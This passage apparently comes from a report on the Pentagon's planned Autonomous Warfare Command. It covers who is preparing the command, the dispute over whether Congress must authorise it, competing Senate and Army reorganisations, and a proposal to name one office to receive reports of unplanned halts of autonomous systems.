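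In Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026), Hegseth describes another change planned for 2027, an Autonomous Warfare Command that would spread autonomous systems across the armed forces. Owen West, former head of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, is preparing it with Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL. According to Vincent, the Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January, before the command's planned start in October.

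The command does not exist yet, and sources disagree on whether Congress must authorise it. Vincent reports that a new combatant command requires authorisation by law. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* argues that the president can create one under existing law if he notifies Congress within 60 days, as he did with Space Command in 2019. The second account is more convincing because it cites the statute and a precedent. It adds that the planned budget and purchasing powers may need new legislation. The Senate would also have to confirm the commander.

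The Senate committee's defence bill proposes an alternative, a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command with its own budget and authority over operational tests. The Army is also reorganising, with a new Futures and Autonomous Systems Command and a single executive for buying autonomous equipment. These changes could leave a unit unsure where to report a software fault that affects several services. The Pentagon could prevent this if, before any new command takes over, it names one office to receive reports of every unplanned halt, including those that cause no damage.
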